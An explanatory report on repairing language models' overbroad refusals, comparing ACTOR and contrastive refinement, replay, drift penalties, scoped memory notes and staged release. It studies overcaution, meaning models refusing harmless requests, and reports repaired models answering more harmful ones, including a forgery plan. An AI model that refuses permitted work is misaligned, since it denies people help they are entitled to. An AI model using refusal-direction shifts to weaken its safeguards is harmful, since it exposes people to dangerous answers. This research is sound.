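A rollback removes an aversion along with everything the model has learned since. Training on helpful answers to the harmless parts of refused requests is less drastic, but in the trigger study it left many mistaken refusals. Two other methods work on the model's internal representations.

ACTOR, from Dabas and colleagues, builds on their finding that requests further along the refusal direction need a larger shift before the model answers. It trains the model to make that shift itself. If a is a request's activation and R is the refusal direction, the target for a harmless request is

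target = a − α (R·a / |R|²) R

The fraction measures how far the request lies along R, so a request the model strongly refuses moves further than one it nearly answers. For harmful requests, the minus sign becomes a plus, which strengthens the refusal. The number α sets the size of the shift. Moving every request by the same amount instead made the model produce nonsense.

ACTOR changes the weights of only one middle layer, and training took four minutes on a single processor. It also needed few examples of the problem. After training on ten harmless prompts that sound dangerous, 210 ordinary requests and a set of harmful ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 89.7% of harmless-sounding test requests, compared with 90.7% after training on the full set.

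Lu and colleagues add a stage called contrastive refinement before ordinary safety training to reduce the similarity they had measured between harmful and harmless-sounding requests. The stage uses 500 harmful and 250 harmless-sounding prompts. It pulls activations within each group together and pushes the two groups apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed.

In the table, compliance is the share of harmless-sounding requests that the model answers, and safety is the share of harmful requests that it handles safely. For contrastive refinement, "without" means the same safety training without the extra stage, and compliance is averaged over the four tests that supplied none of that stage's training prompts.

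| Method and model | Compliance without | Compliance with | Safety without | Safety with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR, Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| ACTOR, Llama-2-13B | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| ACTOR, Gemma-7B | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5% | 88.3% | 72% | 81% |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 88.0% | 95% | 94% |
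| Contrastive refinement, Llama-3-8B | 81.8% | 91.5% | 93% | 91% |

The two methods were tested on different models and with different tests, so the table doesn't show which is better. Some of ACTOR's training prompts came from four of its five compliance tests, although the test prompts were different. On the fifth test, Llama-2-7B's compliance rose from 76% to 94%.

Lu and colleagues also added the 250 harmless-sounding prompts directly to safety training. Average compliance on the four tests didn't change in two of the models, and rose from 72.0% to 77.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. This supports the view that correct examples are not always enough.

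Contrastive refinement lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a science quiz from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred the refined model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained version only 46% of the time. The method also requires a company to repeat safety training, so it suits the next model better than one already in use. ACTOR can repair an existing model, and it hardly changed general-knowledge scores. Both studies dealt with refusals from broad safety training, and neither tested an aversion that came from a single complaint.

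### Why compliance and safety conflict

Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the model refuses 16% of the harmless requests and answers 16% of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts mistaken refusals to about 2%, but the model then answers half of the harmful requests.

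Moving the threshold reduces either wrongful refusals or harmful answers, but increases the other. If training raises the harmful requests' average score to 4, a threshold of 2 keeps both error rates at about 2%. Contrastive refinement aims to separate harmful from harmless requests in this way. Both compliance and safety improved in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in the other five cases compliance rose and safety fell slightly.

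Lu and colleagues argue that ACTOR relies on harmful and harmless-sounding requests already being easy to separate inside the model, and that often they aren't. Dabas and colleagues report that a flat boundary perfectly separated the requests their model refused from those it answered. But some of the refused requests were harmless, so this result doesn't show that harmful requests are easy to separate from harmless ones.

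### Keeping the rest of the model unchanged

Any of these repairs can disturb other behaviour. One safeguard is replay, which mixes examples of earlier behaviour into the new training, as in the experiment with fictional people.

A small number of safety examples may be enough to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37 without safety examples, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, and 1.19 with 150 refusals of harmful requests chosen to cover different kinds of harm.

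With 1,000 such refusals, the harm score fell to 0.53, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Replaying as many refusals as possible could therefore bring back the overbroad aversion a company is trying to repair, so the company also needs to replay helpful answers to harmless requests.

Another safeguard is a drift penalty, a charge for departing from the old model's answers. SLIFT's Generalist has one. Training pulls it towards the answers the original model would give after seeing the correction, and also towards those it gives without the correction. If λ is the strength of the second pull, the best compromise is

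new probability ∝ (probability with the correction)^(1/(1+λ)) × (probability without it)^(λ/(1+λ))

Suppose the model gives the right answer 10% of the time without the correction and 90% of the time with it. If λ is 1, the trained model gives the right answer 50% of the time, so the penalty cancels half of the lesson. If λ is 0.25, it gives the right answer 79% of the time. Where the correction makes no difference to the answer, the penalty doesn't conflict with the lesson.

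C3PO applies its constraint only to requests outside the feedback's scope, which avoids this direct conflict. But when Stephan and colleagues used a stricter constraint that matched the old model's full set of probabilities for each next word, the model followed the feedback much less well where it did apply. A model may need some freedom to change its behavior on other requests in order to learn the lesson.

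### Memory notes with scope, source and expiry

With memory notes, a company can limit a lesson without any training. A narrower version of the note about rigour might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applies when | The user asks for comments on coursework before handing it in |
| Lesson | Point out errors that would lose marks |
| Source | The user, in one conversation, about a tutor's feedback |
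| Expires | At the end of term, unless the user renews it |

Some systems already use parts of this format. In *Who Remembers What?* (2026), the memory writer's instructions require each entry to state when it applies, in words that would make sense in a different task. The writer must also choose whether an entry covers everyone, one user, one agent, or one user with one agent. The instructions treat a graded failure as strong evidence, but a timeout or an error as no evidence. This rule would stop an agent from learning to avoid a tool because of one lost connection.

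The writer may delete a note only if a later task disproves it. This protects useful lessons, but it's risky for aversions, because an agent that avoids something may never do the task that would disprove the note. An expiry date solves this by making the agent try again even if nothing has disproved the note.

There is little evidence about how long notes should last. *REM* (2026), which describes a memory system for coding agents, did not measure how stored fixes age as the code changes. It found that memory helped some agents but made the strongest ones worse, though most models had only one run per condition. It recommends a short trial without memory. When a note expires, the software should remove it, not just add a newer one, because Xiang and colleagues found that an outdated memory can influence an answer even when the agent recognises the update.

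The source of a note affects how much an agent should trust it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat its own observations differently from an untrusted agent's claims. Otherwise, a complaint passed between several agents could look like a fact by the time it reaches the last one.

Writing down a note's scope isn't enough, since even permission notes that seemed narrow led to unsafe actions. Agents also rarely record limits on their own. Liang and colleagues found that when users asked for speed on one task, only 32 of 575 notes limited that priority to the task. It is safer for the software to check the scope and load the note only when it applies, so that the agent doesn't see it when it doesn't apply.

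*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats each lesson as a hypothesis with a stated condition for using it. Before storing a lesson, the system tries it on three sets of tasks: ones it should improve, similar-looking ones where it might do harm, and ones the agent already solves. It keeps the lesson only if the average gain is large enough and both the failure rate on the second set and the damage on the third are small enough. If the failures fall in a distinct group of situations, the system narrows the condition once and tests again.

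In an earlier experiment, broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and many of the harmful ones kept their benefits when narrowed. Errors built up fastest when agents kept any lesson that improved the original task. With the new system, 3.6% of the lessons agents stored were harmful. The software stops loading a lesson that later causes too many failures.

All of this requires an automatic way to tell whether a task succeeded. That is realistic for a failed purchase or a broken program, but much harder for a complaint about tone.

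### When narrowing reopens the original failure

The main objection to all these repairs is that an aversion may be preventing real harm. After the ACTOR repair, Gemma-7B answered 7.5% of harmful requests instead of 6%, a quarter more. The trigger-based remedy had a similar drawback. In Llama-2-7B, raising α above its best value quickly made the model less safe, so a company that raised it to get a few more helpful answers could lose much of the protection.

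Compliance scores can hide this problem. In one of ACTOR's examples, a user designing a board game asks how players could claim more fictional children than they have. The original model declined, while the repaired one gave a plan that included forging convincing birth certificates. The plan is harmless inside the game, but a test that checks only whether the model helped would give the same score to a plan that also worked outside it.

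A company can answer the objection by testing for the original failure as thoroughly as for mistaken refusals. It can adapt the three sets used by Tang and colleagues, which for a repair would be the harmless requests that the model should now answer, the original failure with close variants, and ordinary tasks that already worked. The variants should include disguised requests, because a model may refuse a plain harmful request but answer it inside a story or a computer program.

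These tests have to be large. Suppose the assistant from the child's medicine example refuses 97% of dose calculations, and a repair would lower this to 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with separate samples, a tester needs about 1,500 calculations for each version. A test with only the 200 calculations used to measure the aversion's breadth would probably miss it.

The difference could still matter. If the assistant gets a million requests a day and 10,000 of them are plainly worded dose calculations, the repaired version would do 200 more calculations a day. If one in 20 is wrong, ten more parents get a wrong dose each day. If the repair also halves the new mistaken refusals, it restores 10,900 harmless answers a day. Many companies would still reject the repair. They might accept it if the assistant sent calculations to a tool that pharmacists had checked, because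 refusing would then prevent less harm.

When a failure is too rare to show up in any practical test, a company can release the repair in stages, starting where a mistake would do little damage. Graded exposure similarly brought simulated agents back to a route they had avoided. The company should keep the stricter version ready to restore if the original failure happens again.
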